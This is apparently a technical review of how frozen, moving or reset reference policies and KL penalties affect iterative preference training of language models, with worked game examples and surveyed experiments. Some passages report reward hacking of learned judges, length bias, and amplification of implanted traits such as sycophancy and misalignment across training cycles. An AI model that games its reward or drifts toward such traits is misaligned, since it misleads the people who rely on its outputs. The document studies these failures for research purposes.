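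(win rate against the opponent) − β · KL(π ‖ π_0) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_t)

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses separate terms for the two purposes of a reference. One term keeps the new policy close to the latest one, which keeps the updates stable. The other keeps it close to the starting model, which helps avoid reward hacking. In a cyclic game, the second term is also necessary for stability, because without it (β = 0) the policy spirals outwards.

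In the rock-paper-scissors example, a frozen reference with β = 0.1 produced the large swings above. Adding a penalty for distance from the latest policy makes the equal mixture stable when τ exceeds 0.1. At τ = 0.3, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and a nearby policy shrinks by a quarter each round. The equilibrium is the same as with the frozen reference alone. Raising β to 0.4 instead would also stop the swings, but a stronger pull towards the starting model generally moves the equilibrium.

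This is consistent with the earlier table, where giving the latest policy a larger share of the reference made things worse. The table kept the total penalty fixed, so a larger share for the latest policy meant less weight on the starting model. Here the starting model keeps its full weight and the total penalty grows. As before, the two penalties act like a single penalty of β + τ towards a mixture, in which the latest policy's share is τ/(β + τ). INPO's update is the model of Chen and colleagues with λ = 1 and α equal to this share. Their convergence condition doesn't reflect the benefit of the τ penalty, because for this cycle it reduces to β above 0.26 whatever the value of τ.

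Three methods of this kind have proofs about the last policy. Sokota and colleagues introduced magnetic mirror descent in 2022 and called the fixed anchor a magnet. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) restates its guarantee and builds on it. Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, measures one distance from a mixture of the latest policy and the starting model, and also uses that mixture as the opponent. INPO trains against the latest policy and turns the update into a squared loss on preference pairs, much like IPO's.

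| Method | Opponent | Bound on KL from the equilibrium to the policy after T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | Latest policy | Initial KL · (τ/(β + τ))^T |
| Nash-MD | Mixture of latest policy and starting model | 8/(β²(T + 1)) |
| INPO | Latest policy | 32C²/(β²(T + 1)) |

The first bound requires small steps, with τ at least L²/β, where L measures how quickly win rates change with the policy. For the cycle, L is 0.3, so at β = 0.1 the theorem requires τ of at least 0.9, although 0.3 works near the equilibrium. In the other two bounds, the weight on the latest policy grows from round to round. INPO's constant C is 1 under the assumption that no response's log probability moves more than 1/β from its starting value at any point in the run.

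These guarantees are too loose for short runs. At β = 0.1, the earlier cap of 1/(2β) puts the equilibrium in the table at most 5 nats from the starting model. Nash-MD's bound is 800/(T + 1), so it takes about 160 rounds to fall below 5 nats. INPO's bound takes about 640. Nash-MD's implementation makes small policy-gradient updates on fresh responses, so a run can include many of them. INPO collects and labels a new dataset every round, so hundreds of rounds would be expensive.

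Experiments with language models offer some support. Munos and colleagues trained summarisation models against opponents that mixed the current policy and the starting model in different proportions, then had a large model, PaLM 2, compare the summaries. A policy trained against an opponent with a starting-model share of 0.125 won 59% of comparisons with one trained purely against itself, and 84% with one trained only against the starting model. Policies trained with shares of 0.25 and 0.375 won only 50.4% and 54.5% of comparisons with the pure self-play policy. All the runs penalised distance from the starting model, so the experiment tests the choice of opponent. The researchers didn't tune each method and say they weren't trying to show that one is better.

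Zhang and colleagues report that INPO, applied to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2, a relative improvement of at least 27.7% over earlier online methods. Those methods differ from INPO in their losses as well as their distance terms, so we can't attribute the gain to the second distance term.

### The price of a fixed anchor

A fixed anchor leads to the equilibrium of a modified game, in which both players are penalized for moving away from the starting model. In the cycle above, the penalty did no harm because the starting model happened to be the original game's equilibrium. Suppose instead that the starting model answers rock 80% of the time and paper and scissors 10% each. With β = 0.1, the modified game's equilibrium is 47% rock, 12% scissors and 41% paper. A rival that always answers paper beats this equilibrium policy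 61% of the time and the starting model 71% of the time.

In general, a rival's advantage over an even split is at most β times the rival's KL divergence from the starting model. The policy can therefore lose clearly only to rivals that often give responses the starting model rarely produces. A smaller β reduces the loss but slows convergence. For the cycle, halving a small deviation at the best possible rate takes about five rounds at β = 0.1 and about 400 at β = 0.01.

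Moving the anchor avoids this choice. Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), which Pérolat and colleagues used in a program that plays the board game Stratego at human level, works towards the equilibrium of the modified game, makes that policy the new anchor, and repeats. In the example with 80% rock, solving each modified game exactly gives:

| | Starting model | 1st equilibrium | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
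|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 80% | 47% | 27% | 27% | 31% |
| Scissors | 10% | 12% | 25% | 36% | 37% |
| Paper | 10% | 41% | 48% | 37% | 32% |
| Best rival's win rate | 71% | 61% | 56% | 53% | 52% |

R-NaD moves its anchor just as replacing the reference does, yet its policy approaches the original equilibrium instead of spiralling away. The two methods differ in how much training happens between moves. A reference replaced every round moves after a single response to the last policy, while R-NaD moves its anchor only after the policy has become stable against itself.

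For this cycle, with β = 0.1 and τ = 0.3, the calculated minimum wait between anchor moves is four rounds. Moving the anchor after every one, two or three rounds makes small deviations grow by 6% to 11% per move, so the method diverges. Moving it after every four rounds shrinks them by about 5% per move, and after every six by 38%, so the method converges. Solving the game fully before each move shrinks them by half.

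### What is proved about moving the anchor?

Wang and colleagues published convergence theorems for magnetic mirror descent with a changing magnet in 2024. Holeček and Lisý (2026) nonetheless write in *NashDreamer* that, to the best of their knowledge, no such results exist, and they contrast the method with R-NaD, which they describe as provably convergent. The disagreement depends on what the 2024 theorems cover.

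Their first result assumes that each modified game is solved exactly before the anchor moves. Every move then reduces the KL divergence from the nearest equilibrium of the original game, and the sequence converges to an equilibrium, though the theorem gives no rate. The argument works with any method that can solve the modified games, including magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet. If moving the anchor between games counts as changing the magnet, the statement in *NashDreamer* is too strong.

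The second result is meant to cover the practical version, which moves the anchor after a set number of updates. But its proof lets that number go to infinity, which reduces it to the exact case. The proof therefore gives no finite interval that guarantees convergence, and in the rock-paper-scissors example the method diverges when the interval is short.

A third theorem allows approximate solutions and gives a rate of 1/√N after N moves. It requires a smooth distance function, and its proof uses ordinary squared distance. KL divergence isn't smooth in this sense, because its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. Language models give most responses probabilities close to zero. The proof also requires the error remaining in each game's solution to shrink as N grows.

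These theorems thus prove convergence when the anchor moves after each complete solution. They don't settle whether training converges with KL penalties and a fixed, finite interval between anchor updates, which is what trainers use, and Holeček and Lisý are right about that case. R-NaD's guarantee also assumes an ideal process, which the reported implementation, with neural networks and sampled games, only approximates.

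Their experiments on games don't clearly favour either kind of anchor. They trained opponents to exploit each policy and estimated how much those opponents could gain, so lower scores are better. In a 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, R-NaD reached 0.36, while magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet stayed at 0.73. In a small version of Battleship, the fixed magnet did slightly better, at 1.02 against 1.16, but the difference was within the variation between runs. The two methods also apply the penalty differently, so the anchor isn't the only possible cause of the differences in score.

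Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma language model for safety over three rounds of MPO. A separate model that scores harmfulness rated its answers at 6.4 before training and −11.4 afterwards, where lower is safer. In an ablation, updating the reference worked clearly better than keeping it fixed. MPO normally replaces the opponent and the reference at the same time, so this comparison isolates the reference's effect only if the opponent was still being replaced in the fixed-reference run. Three rounds are also too few to show whether the policy was converging.

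They also tested a version that subtracts the penalty from the reward instead of adding it to the loss. In theory the two are equivalent, but this version reached only −4.8 after the same three rounds. Its penalty weight was a tenth as large, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the result is a reason for caution about applying conclusions from exact updates to trained networks.

Wang and colleagues say the original game's equilibrium is the one that reflects true human preferences, but the win rates in their experiments came from a trained preference model. The model they used for the safety runs scored 81% on safety questions and 42% on difficult chat questions in RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers. Guessing would score 50%. Moving the anchor therefore takes the policy towards the equilibrium of the preference model's preferences, including its mistakes.

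## What has been seen to drift when models train on their own outputs?

Most of the instability in the previous section came from exact updates on small tables of responses. Several groups have trained real models on their own outputs for multiple rounds. Implanted traits sometimes grew stronger, and answers became longer and less varied. But none of these experiments changed only the reference policy, so they are better evidence of what drifts than of what a frozen reference would prevent.

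### Implanted traits

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* covers the widest range of traits. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) The researchers used a few examples to implant one of seven traits in a model: mystical bliss, misalignment, hopelessness, superstitious optimism about luck, sycophancy, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, or misanthropy. In each later cycle, they trained on text written by the previous cycle's model. GPT-4o-mini scored answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale of 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if its score at cycle 4 or later was at least 15 points above its score just after implantation.

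Two of the three training methods were plain imitation, one of chat answers and the other of free-form documents. Imitation has no reference policy, and each cycle normally restarted from the initial model, so only the text carried over between cycles. Traits amplified in 12 of 270 document runs. The outcome of the chat runs depended on small details. For the luck trait, 24 seed examples could produce amplification, while 26 produced a score near zero by cycle 6. When the researchers repeated chat runs with new random seeds, traits amplified in 43 of 170 repeats that reused the original implanted model, but in only 1 of 170 when they implanted the trait afresh.

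A model already matches the distribution of its own samples, so training it to imitate them exactly would leave it unchanged. Any change comes from sampling noise and imperfect training, which don't push the model in a consistent direction.

The third method was DPO, on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Each cycle after the first used 40 to 160 preference pairs, with β between 0.025 and 0.4. The researchers compared two versions:

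| | Continued | Restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Previous cycle's model | Initial model |
| Reference policy | Previous cycle's model | Initial model |
| Source of preferred answers | Previous cycle's model | Previous cycle's model |
| Source of rejected answers | Initial model | Initial model |
| Outcome | Luck and bliss grew strongly, misanthropy moderately, misalignment very little | No clear growth in luck or misanthropy |

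The continued runs mostly kept high coherence scores as the trait grew, although in one bliss run sentences were much shorter on average by cycle 4. The model also spread its probability over more possible next words at first, so this wasn't entropy collapse. Variety fell sharply only in three runs with a weak penalty and relatively large datasets, and those runs also lost coherence. Continued DPO is the most worrying of the three methods because a model can become much more biased while still appearing to work.

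### What the preference pairs rewarded

The design of the DPO experiment made amplification likely from the start. No person or reward model compared the answers. The latest model's answer always won, and the initial model's answer always lost. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these labels are the same as those from a judge with the following reward:

r(y) = log(π_(t−1)(y) / π_0(y))

The reward of a response is how much training has already raised its log probability. Maximising this reward pushes the policy further in the direction it has already moved.

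The closed-form solution gives the size of the push. Let d_t(y) be the log-ratio log(π_t(y)/π_0(y)) after cycle t, ignoring constants. With exact optimisation:

Continued: d_t = (1 + 1/β) · d_(t−1)

Restarted: d_t = (1/β) · d_(t−1)

At β = 0.1, each cycle would multiply every log-ratio by 11 in the continued version and by 10 in the restarted one, so a frozen reference would give almost no protection. The cap of R/β nats on the distance from the starting model still applies, but R is now the range of the policy's own log-ratios, which grows every cycle. Freezing the reference would stop the growth only if β were at least 1, well above any value in the study.

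Yet the restarted runs stayed nearly flat, so something other than the reference must have limited their drift, probably short training. With two pairs per update, a cycle of 40 to 160 pairs makes only 20 to 80 updates. Suppose this moves the model one step towards its target, however far away the target is. A restarted model is then one step from the initial model after every cycle, while a continued model is five steps away after five cycles. The only restarted setting that amplified fits this explanation, since it combined 600 pairs per cycle with a learning rate that didn't decay, although its growth stopped after the second cycle.

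To isolate the reference's effect, the experiment would need a version that continues from the latest weights but keeps the initial model as the reference. Judging from the DPO loss, this version would probably drift too, but more slowly. A frozen reference would slow training only after the policy had moved a long way, because a pair's weight in the update falls by about half only when the gap between the two answers' log-ratios reaches 1/β, or 10 nats at β = 0.1.

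Continuing from the latest weights isn't enough to cause amplification either, since the researchers found no significant amplification when they trained one model continuously on its own documents. A preference loss pushes the model in a particular direction, which imitation doesn't do. Taking the rejected answers from the model two cycles back still reliably produced amplification, because the pairs then reward the latest change instead of the total change.

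The paper recommends limiting how many DPO cycles build on one another. Restarting removes the drift but also discards any useful progress that the new training data doesn't carry over. How much the warning applies to ordinary training depends on the judge. The concern was about users who consistently prefer the newest model's answers, which is plausible for a trait like sycophancy. A judge with fixed standards wouldn't reward a model just for moving further from its starting point.

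### Length

Outside judges have biases of their own, and the best documented is a preference for long answers. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this bias with PairRM, the small reward model to which He and colleagues attributed the longer answers they saw. Shen and colleagues replaced the reference policy every round.

Even a single round of DPO lengthened answers when the model trained on its own responses. With Mistral-7B as the model and PairRM as the judge, answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 2,198 characters after training on the model's own responses, compared with 1,623 after training on other models' responses. The length-controlled win rate was also higher, at 23.7% compared with 20.8%, so the extra length came with some real improvement. Splitting a fixed number of pairs into more, smaller rounds improved performance further but made answers much longer.

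Shen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the similarity between preferred and rejected responses. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the pairs scored 0.86 when the model wrote both responses and 0.64 when the responses came from other sources. Responses that are almost equally good are hard for a reward model to rank, and the DPO loss may then be too sensitive to small differences. A slight bias towards length would also decide more comparisons when the responses are this close.

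Their remedy makes the reference count for more. It multiplies the reference's log-odds between the two responses by 1 + α, where α is a positive number that the trainer chooses. If each round is exact, the solution becomes:

π(y) = π_ref(y)^(1+α) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Response length has a correlation of −0.69 with log probability under the reference, so the larger exponent penalizes longer responses. The full method also rewards the policy for keeping the preferred responses likely. On Mistral-7B, its responses averaged 2,423 characters and its length-controlled win rate was 29.6%, compared with 2,736 characters and 26.4% for a published iterative DPO model with the same judge. A replaced reference can therefore restrain length to some extent if the loss gives it more weight.

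SimPO, which has no reference policy, produced much longer answers than the other methods in the same iterative setup, even though its loss divides by length. This is only weak evidence that a reference helps, because SimPO's loss also differs from DPO's in other ways and the study had no run with a frozen reference. Stronger base models generally had less trouble with length.

### Variety and harder problems

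Checking answers against a known solution does not favor longer ones. Even so, Wu, Li and Liu (*Progress or Regress?*, 2024) found that other qualities declined as accuracy rose. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on common-sense questions, two mathematics datasets and programming. In each round, the latest model wrote 50 answers per problem. The researchers then used supervised training on the correct answers, DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, or the two in alternation.

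Accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds, then levelled off or fell slightly. On grade-school mathematics, Mistral-7B rose from 62% to a peak of 69% with supervised training, 71% with DPO and 73% with the alternating method. But under all three methods, the answers became steadily less varied, whether the researchers measured wording, meaning or the equations in solutions. This happened for both correct and incorrect answers, and a 70-billion-parameter model trained with the alternating method also lost variety.

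Wu and colleagues also found that the first-round model, given up to 64 attempts, could solve nearly all the problems that only later models solved on the first try. The researchers conclude that training mostly taught models to select answers they could already produce. The mathematics results support this more convincingly than the common-sense results, which add little because each question has five options and random guessing would almost certainly find the right one within 64 attempts.

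To test skills outside the training data, Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on grade-school mathematics and tested it on competition algebra. Accuracy fell with supervised training and with the alternating method, but rose with DPO. The relative gap between the easiest and hardest problems widened under all three methods. This doesn't establish their claim that DPO's gains came at the expense of harder problems, because a relative gap can widen while accuracy improves on both. For example, it would widen if accuracy went from 40% to 50% on easy problems and from 10% to 11% on hard ones. The 70-billion-parameter model also got better at the harder mathematics test.

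The paper's DPO loss uses the supervised fine-tuned model as its reference, but Wu and colleagues don't specify whether later rounds kept or replaced it. The supervised runs, which had no reference, also lost variety. Some loss of variety is unavoidable even with a frozen reference, because moving probability from wrong answers to right ones leaves fewer answers in use.

Skills can also decline when the judge has direct access to the outputs that show them. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on several Indian languages with a judge that read each full answer. Scores for following instructions about a supplied passage rose by about five points, but the F1 score for extracting short answers from a passage, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell by two-thirds. The paper suggests that a helpfulness judge favors fluent prose and so does little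 to preserve the skill of extracting short answers. This result comes from one run in one language, but it shows why a broad judge may not replace a limit on distance from the reference policy.

### Models that grade themselves

In self-rewarding training, one model both generates answers and scores them. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and on examples of grading. The model then generated four answers to each new prompt, scored them out of five, and trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. They did this twice with β = 0.1, starting each round from the previous model. The main text doesn't specify which model was used as the DPO reference.

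| | After fine-tuning | After first DPO round | After second DPO round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |

The judge's agreement with human rankings improved slightly, although neither round added new grading examples. However, Yuan and colleagues measured this agreement on a fixed set of responses, and a judge can do well on those and still overrate the long answers that its own training now produces. Response length more than doubled, and these win rates don't account for it. Scores on several unrelated benchmarks slipped, though MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed level.

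Later work is less encouraging about longer runs. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) compares using a model's own implicit reward as the judge with asking the model to grade answers. With both methods, the length-controlled win rate fell in the third round. For a Llama 3 model that graded its own answers, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from about 22% to 17% with the length correction and from about 22% to 20% without it. The researchers reused the same prompts every round and think fresh prompts might help.

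Other follow-ups try to improve the judge. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own judgements and trains on the results. According to the survey, a judge that stops improving limits the feedback and leads to reward hacking. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual reasoning steps, then trains the latest model on those judgements. Starting each round from the latest model does not determine which reference policy the loss uses.

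*Why Self-Rewarding Works* makes the role of the reference explicit.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an idealised version in which a response's reward is its log probability under the latest policy, which is also the reference. In the exact solution, each round raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. With β = 1, a model that gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% would give the first 69%, 84% and 96% of the time after one, two and three rounds. This helps if the model's most likely answer is right, but makes the model more confident in its mistake if that answer is wrong.

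Freezing the reference in this loop would slow the concentration but might not stop it. At β = 1, the favourite's share would be 69%, 77% and 84% after the same three rounds and would keep rising, while at β = 2 it would settle at 69%. As with the implanted traits, a frozen reference limits the policy only if the penalty is strong enough to outweigh a reward that grows as the policy drifts.

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) avoids this by using human-written answers as the preferred ones. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), they are always preferred to the previous round's answers to the same prompts. Training stops changing the model only when its distribution matches the human data, so the quality of that data limits the model's quality. Reaching that match requires replacing the reference each round. With a frozen reference and β = 0.1,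 even if each round were solved exactly, the model could stop changing only at a blend that gives the starting model's log probabilities a weight of 9% and the human data's 91%. SPIN can safely update its reference because the human answers stay fixed.

### Human data as an anchor

Research on self-consuming loops studies this kind of anchor more generally. In these loops, people pick the outputs they like and developers train the next model on them. According to later summaries, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proved that a single model in such a loop moves towards the outputs that maximise users' reward, provided users' preferences are fixed.

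The mathematics closely resembles that of a replaced reference. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, suppose that users choose one of K outputs, with odds proportional to exp(τ · r). As K grows, exact retraining on the chosen outputs gives:

p_(t+1)(y) = p_t(y) · exp(τ · r(y)) / Z

This is one round of preference training with penalty strength β = 1/τ and the latest model as the reference, even though the training loss contains no penalty. The effects of selection therefore accumulate over rounds in the same way.

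Wei and colleagues add users whose tastes drift towards what the model shows them. With no real data, an output with a large enough initial advantage takes over completely. They tested this on an image generator trained on ten kinds of picture. When users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. An initial preference for cats made cats dominate instead.

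Mixing in real data each round changes the outcome. If a fraction η of the training data is synthetic, the update becomes:

p_(t+1) = (1 − η) · p_real + η · (distribution of the chosen outputs)

With 90% real data, the ten kinds of picture kept nearly equal shares from both starting preferences. Wei and colleagues prove that every run approaches a single resting point if η is small enough. Their formula requires η to be below about 0.003 when τ = 1, and below one in ten billion when τ = 5, the value used in the image experiments. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why η = 0.1 worked.

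*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) proves that two models training on each other's outputs also settle if both use enough real data. In that setting, however, more human selection can make alignment worse, because its effects pass through the other model. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data did not protect an image generator from people who selected outputs maliciously.

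### Data or penalty?

Both kinds of anchor pull every round towards a fixed distribution, but they limit different things. We can compare them on the earlier prompt, where response A is dull, B is good and C is a bad answer that the judge overrates. We assume that the fixed data has the same distribution as the starting model, τ = 1 and K is very large. If half of each round's data is fixed, the loop settles at the values in the last column. A frozen reference with β = 0.5 gives nearly the same proxy reward.

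| | Start | Frozen reference, β = 0.5 | Half fixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 70% | 21% | 40% |
| Probability of B | 29% | 63% | 23% |
| Probability of C | 1% | 16% | 37% |
| Average proxy reward | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Average true reward | 0.28 | 0.47 | −0.14 |
| KL(π ‖ π_0), nats | 0 | 0.69 | 1.05 |
| KL(π_0 ‖ π), nats | 0 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

Fixed data keeps each response's probability at or above 1 − η times its probability in that data, so KL(π_0 ‖ π) can't exceed −log(1 − η), which is 0.69 nats here. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this direction of KL was the best predictor of forgetting, so fixed data is well suited to limiting it. In the image experiments, half the data was spread evenly over ten classes, so in theory no class could fall below 5%. The four classes that Wei and colleagues wanted to protect ended between 5.9% and 7.7%.

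A penalty mainly limits how much more likely a response can become. With a fixed reward, the limit is exp(R/β) times the response's starting probability, which matters most for rare responses that the judge overrates. Fixed data sets no such limit, so C rises from 1% to 37% even though half of each round's data comes from the starting distribution. With 90% fixed data, C would settle at 1.6%.

C can persist even when human-written data contains no examples of it. Suppose people write A 70% of the time and B 30%. If half of each round's data comes from people, selection nearly doubles C's share each round while C is rare. If 80% comes from people, C's share shrinks by about 9% a round and C dies out. A small amount of real data can therefore preserve good answers without stopping a bad one from spreading.

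Unlike a penalty, data can include answers that people write and the starting model would almost never produce, and people can revise those answers when they notice a problem. Data also costs more than a penalty. Wei and colleagues treat the choice of data as a budget problem in which rare kinds of example are expensive, and their optimised mixture kept all four protected classes above an 8% target even though only a third of the data was real. A trainer could also use both data and a penalty. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* proposes alternating DPO with supervised training on a fixed, curated dataset, because DPO's token-level penalty may not prevent slow drift in broader habits.

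## What is lost by anchoring to the starting model?

A frozen reference holds back good changes along with bad ones. The penalty depends only on how far probabilities have moved, so it penalises a correct answer that the starting model almost never gave as heavily as an equally unlikely exploit of the reward model. Some of the losses follow from the closed-form solution and would remain with perfect optimisation. Others come from the path that gradient updates take or from the way DPO weights its pairs.

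### The price of rare answers

Suppose the starting model gives the right answer to a prompt once in a million samples, and training would raise that to one in two. The cheapest way to do this keeps the relative odds of all the other answers unchanged. The KL divergence from the starting model is then:

0.5 · log(0.5/0.000001) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.999999) = 6.56 − 0.35 ≈ 6.2 nats

At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.62 reward points. The policy gives the answer only half the time, so the answer must be 1.24 points better than the others just to break even. For 50% to be the best probability available, it must be 1.38 points better. The outcome is very sensitive to this gap. An answer that is one point better than the rest ends at 2.2%, and one that is two points better ends at 99.8%. (For real text, the sum applies to a whole kind of answer, such as every wording of the correct solution, because any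 particular long text is improbable.)

Further rounds don't raise the answer's probability above 2.2% unless the reference moves. Whether that is a loss depends on why the answer scores well. A learned reward model is least reliable on answers this rare, so the KL penalty gives useful protection against its errors, but with a sound checker the penalty mostly prevents learning. A trainer can also reduce the penalty by doing supervised fine-tuning first. If that raises the answer's probability to 1%, moving it to 50% adds only 1.6 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of 0.16 points.

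The closed-form solution also preserves ratios that nobody chose. For any two responses:

π(A)/π(B) = π_0(A)/π_0(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio never changes. Suppose the starting model refers to an unnamed nurse as "she" 19 times out of 20, and raters don't mind which pronoun it uses. The trained policy keeps this 19-to-1 ratio however many rounds it goes through. Replacing the reference doesn't help, because each round still multiplies the ratio by 1.

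A frozen reference preserves the original imbalance, but it also makes a correction predictable. A trainer who wants an even split between the pronouns has to give the rarer one 0.29 points more reward at β = 0.1. With a frozen reference, the policy then settles at that even split. If the trainer instead replaces the reference after each round, the same reward produces an even split in the first round and favors the originally rarer pronoun 19 to 1 in the second.

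### How good answers can vanish during training

Coverage is how readily a policy produces the best responses when sampled. Huang and colleagues measure it as the average number of samples needed to see a best response, so lower is better. A policy that learns from its own samples depends on coverage, because it gets no signal about a response it never produces. Huang and colleagues prove that a policy can start with good coverage and then lose nearly all of it while its average reward rises at every step, which they call coverage collapse.

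The example has one prompt and a policy that stores a separate score for each response. The best response earns a reward of 1, the second-best earns 1 − 3ε, and many bad responses earn 0, where ε is the largest shortfall from the maximum reward that the trainer will accept. The starting model gives the best response a probability of 1/6 and the second-best 1/3, and spreads the other half evenly over the bad ones. This is good coverage, since 26 samples would include the best response 99% of the time.

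The learner uses REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. It has exact gradients, which means that it works with true averages and sampling noise plays no part. Without a penalty, each step changes a response's score in proportion to:

(the response's probability) × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

The first factor causes the problem. The average reward is about 0.5 at the start, and the rewards of both good responses exceed it by almost the same amount. But the second-best response is twice as likely as the best one, so its score rises twice as fast. This makes it even more likely, and the gap widens. The table shows a simplified case with very small steps, no penalty, ε close to zero and so many bad responses that their scores hardly move.

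| Best response | Second-best response | All bad responses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 14.3% | 57.1% | 28.6% | 0.71 |
| 5.4% | 86.0% | 8.6% | 0.91 |
| 0.65% | 98.4% | 0.98% | 0.99 |
| 0.07% | 99.8% | 0.10% | 0.999 |

The best response becomes about 250 times rarer while the average reward approaches 1. Once the bad responses are nearly gone, only the difference of 3ε between the two good ones can make the best response more likely again. Each update to its score is proportional to that difference times the response's probability. Both are tiny, so the average reward stays flat for a very long time.

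A KL penalty towards the starting model pulls the best response back, but the trainer has to keep the penalty weak. To come within ε of the maximum reward, the policy must make the best response at least twice as likely as the second-best. It starts half as likely, so the closed-form solution has to multiply the odds by at least four. That requires exp(3ε/β) ≥ 4, or β ≤ 3ε/log 4.

For ε = 0.001, β can be at most 0.0022. If the best response has become 1,000 times rarer than under the starting model, this penalty adds only 0.015 points to its reward, and the update again multiplies that by the response's small probability. A stronger penalty would keep the response from disappearing but hold the final policy too close to the starting model to reach the target.

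### How serious is coverage collapse?

The theorem covers every penalty strength and every learning rate α up to 1/5. Before the policy can stay within ε of the maximum reward, it needs at least this many steps:

exp(1/(4√ε)) / (630 · α · √ε)

Earlier lower bounds of this type relied on some other difficulty, such as sampling noise, parameters shared between responses, or a starting model that rarely gave the best response, none of which is present in this example.

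However, the exponential growth starts late. At the largest learning rate, the formula guarantees about one step for ε = 0.01, 680 steps for ε = 0.001 and 57 billion for ε = 0.0001. The potential loss in reward is also small, because a policy that always gives the second-best response is only 3ε below the maximum. For ε = 0.001 that is 0.003 points, which is probably much less than the error in a typical learned reward model.

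The theorem's guaranteed minimum is far higher for training without the penalty, at about 4 × 10^25 steps for ε = 0.001, so the theorem doesn't support dropping the penalty either. These are lower bounds, so they don't prove that a penalised run is faster, but they are consistent with the anchor helping somewhat.

Huang and colleagues ran a modified example in which the second-best response earns 0.8 and the best one starts with probability 1/16. They gave the frozen-reference run nearly the strongest penalty compatible with a reward of 0.99, and it first reached that reward after 7,364 steps. With a penalty 30 times as strong and a reference reset every 100 steps, the policy reached it in 2,911 steps. Resetting every 10 steps cut this to 520. The reduction is large, though far from exponential, and they designed the example to make it more visible.

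They also say that a squared-loss form of online DPO with a frozen reference is prone to the same collapse because it has the same solution. Sharing a solution isn't enough to show this, since the collapse happens before the policy reaches that solution. The claim is right if the policy draws new pairs for every gradient step, because the expected gradient of that loss is then proportional to the penalised policy gradient. It doesn't necessarily hold for iterative DPO, which takes many steps on each batch of pairs. If each round is solved exactly, the collapse can't happen, because the closed-form solution never makes the top-scoring response less likely.

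### What is proved about reference resets?

To remedy this, Huang and colleagues combine a strong penalty with repeated resets. Their method, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD), solves each round of the mirror descent described earlier only approximately. The strong penalty makes each round an easy, local problem, and the small gains from each round add up across resets.

If every round is exact, the policy follows the accumulation formula from earlier. After t rounds its average reward is at most β · log(C)/t below the maximum, where C is the starting model's coverage. The main theorem allows inexact rounds. Suppose there are T rounds, and each ends within the following KL divergence of its exact solution:

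1/(64 · C · T² · log(eT)) nats

The final shortfall is then at most β · log(2C)/T. On most prompts, every policy along the way also gives a best response at least half as often as the starting model did.

These conditions are strict. With C = 6, β = 1 and a target of ε = 0.01, the theorem requires 249 rounds, each within about six billionths of a nat of its exact solution. The coverage guarantee then holds for at least 80% of prompts.

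Huang and colleagues prove that gradient steps can be this accurate for a simplified policy. Training adjusts only the weights on fixed features of each response, and the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features. For a version of PPO without clipping, the number of gradient steps grows in proportion to C · B³/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors. B bounds the size of the rewards and is derived from the features and their weights. The proof sets β equal to B.

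A penalty this strong keeps every policy within a round close to that round's solution. The solution never gives a response more than e⁴ (about 55) times the probability that the current policy gives it. During coverage collapse, this ratio becomes enormous and the gradient nearly vanishes. TRPO keeps steps small because estimates from old samples become unreliable, but here the strong penalty helps even if every step uses fresh samples.

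As ε shrinks, the number of steps proven sufficient with resets grows polynomially, while the minimum number needed with a frozen reference grows exponentially. But even without its constants and logarithms, the 1/ε³ bound for resets falls below the frozen-reference minimum only when ε is less than about 0.00008. The proofs therefore establish an advantage for resets only at very small ε, and evidence for resets at ordinary accuracy has to come from experiments.

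Huang and colleagues prove similar guarantees for methods that fit log-ratios to rewards with a squared loss. One of these methods compares pairs of responses, much as DPO does, and needs about as many steps as the PPO version. They also find that clipping reduces the amount of data needed when some probability ratios become very large, but their guarantee still depends on the KL penalty. Whether clipping alone can preserve coverage is an open question.

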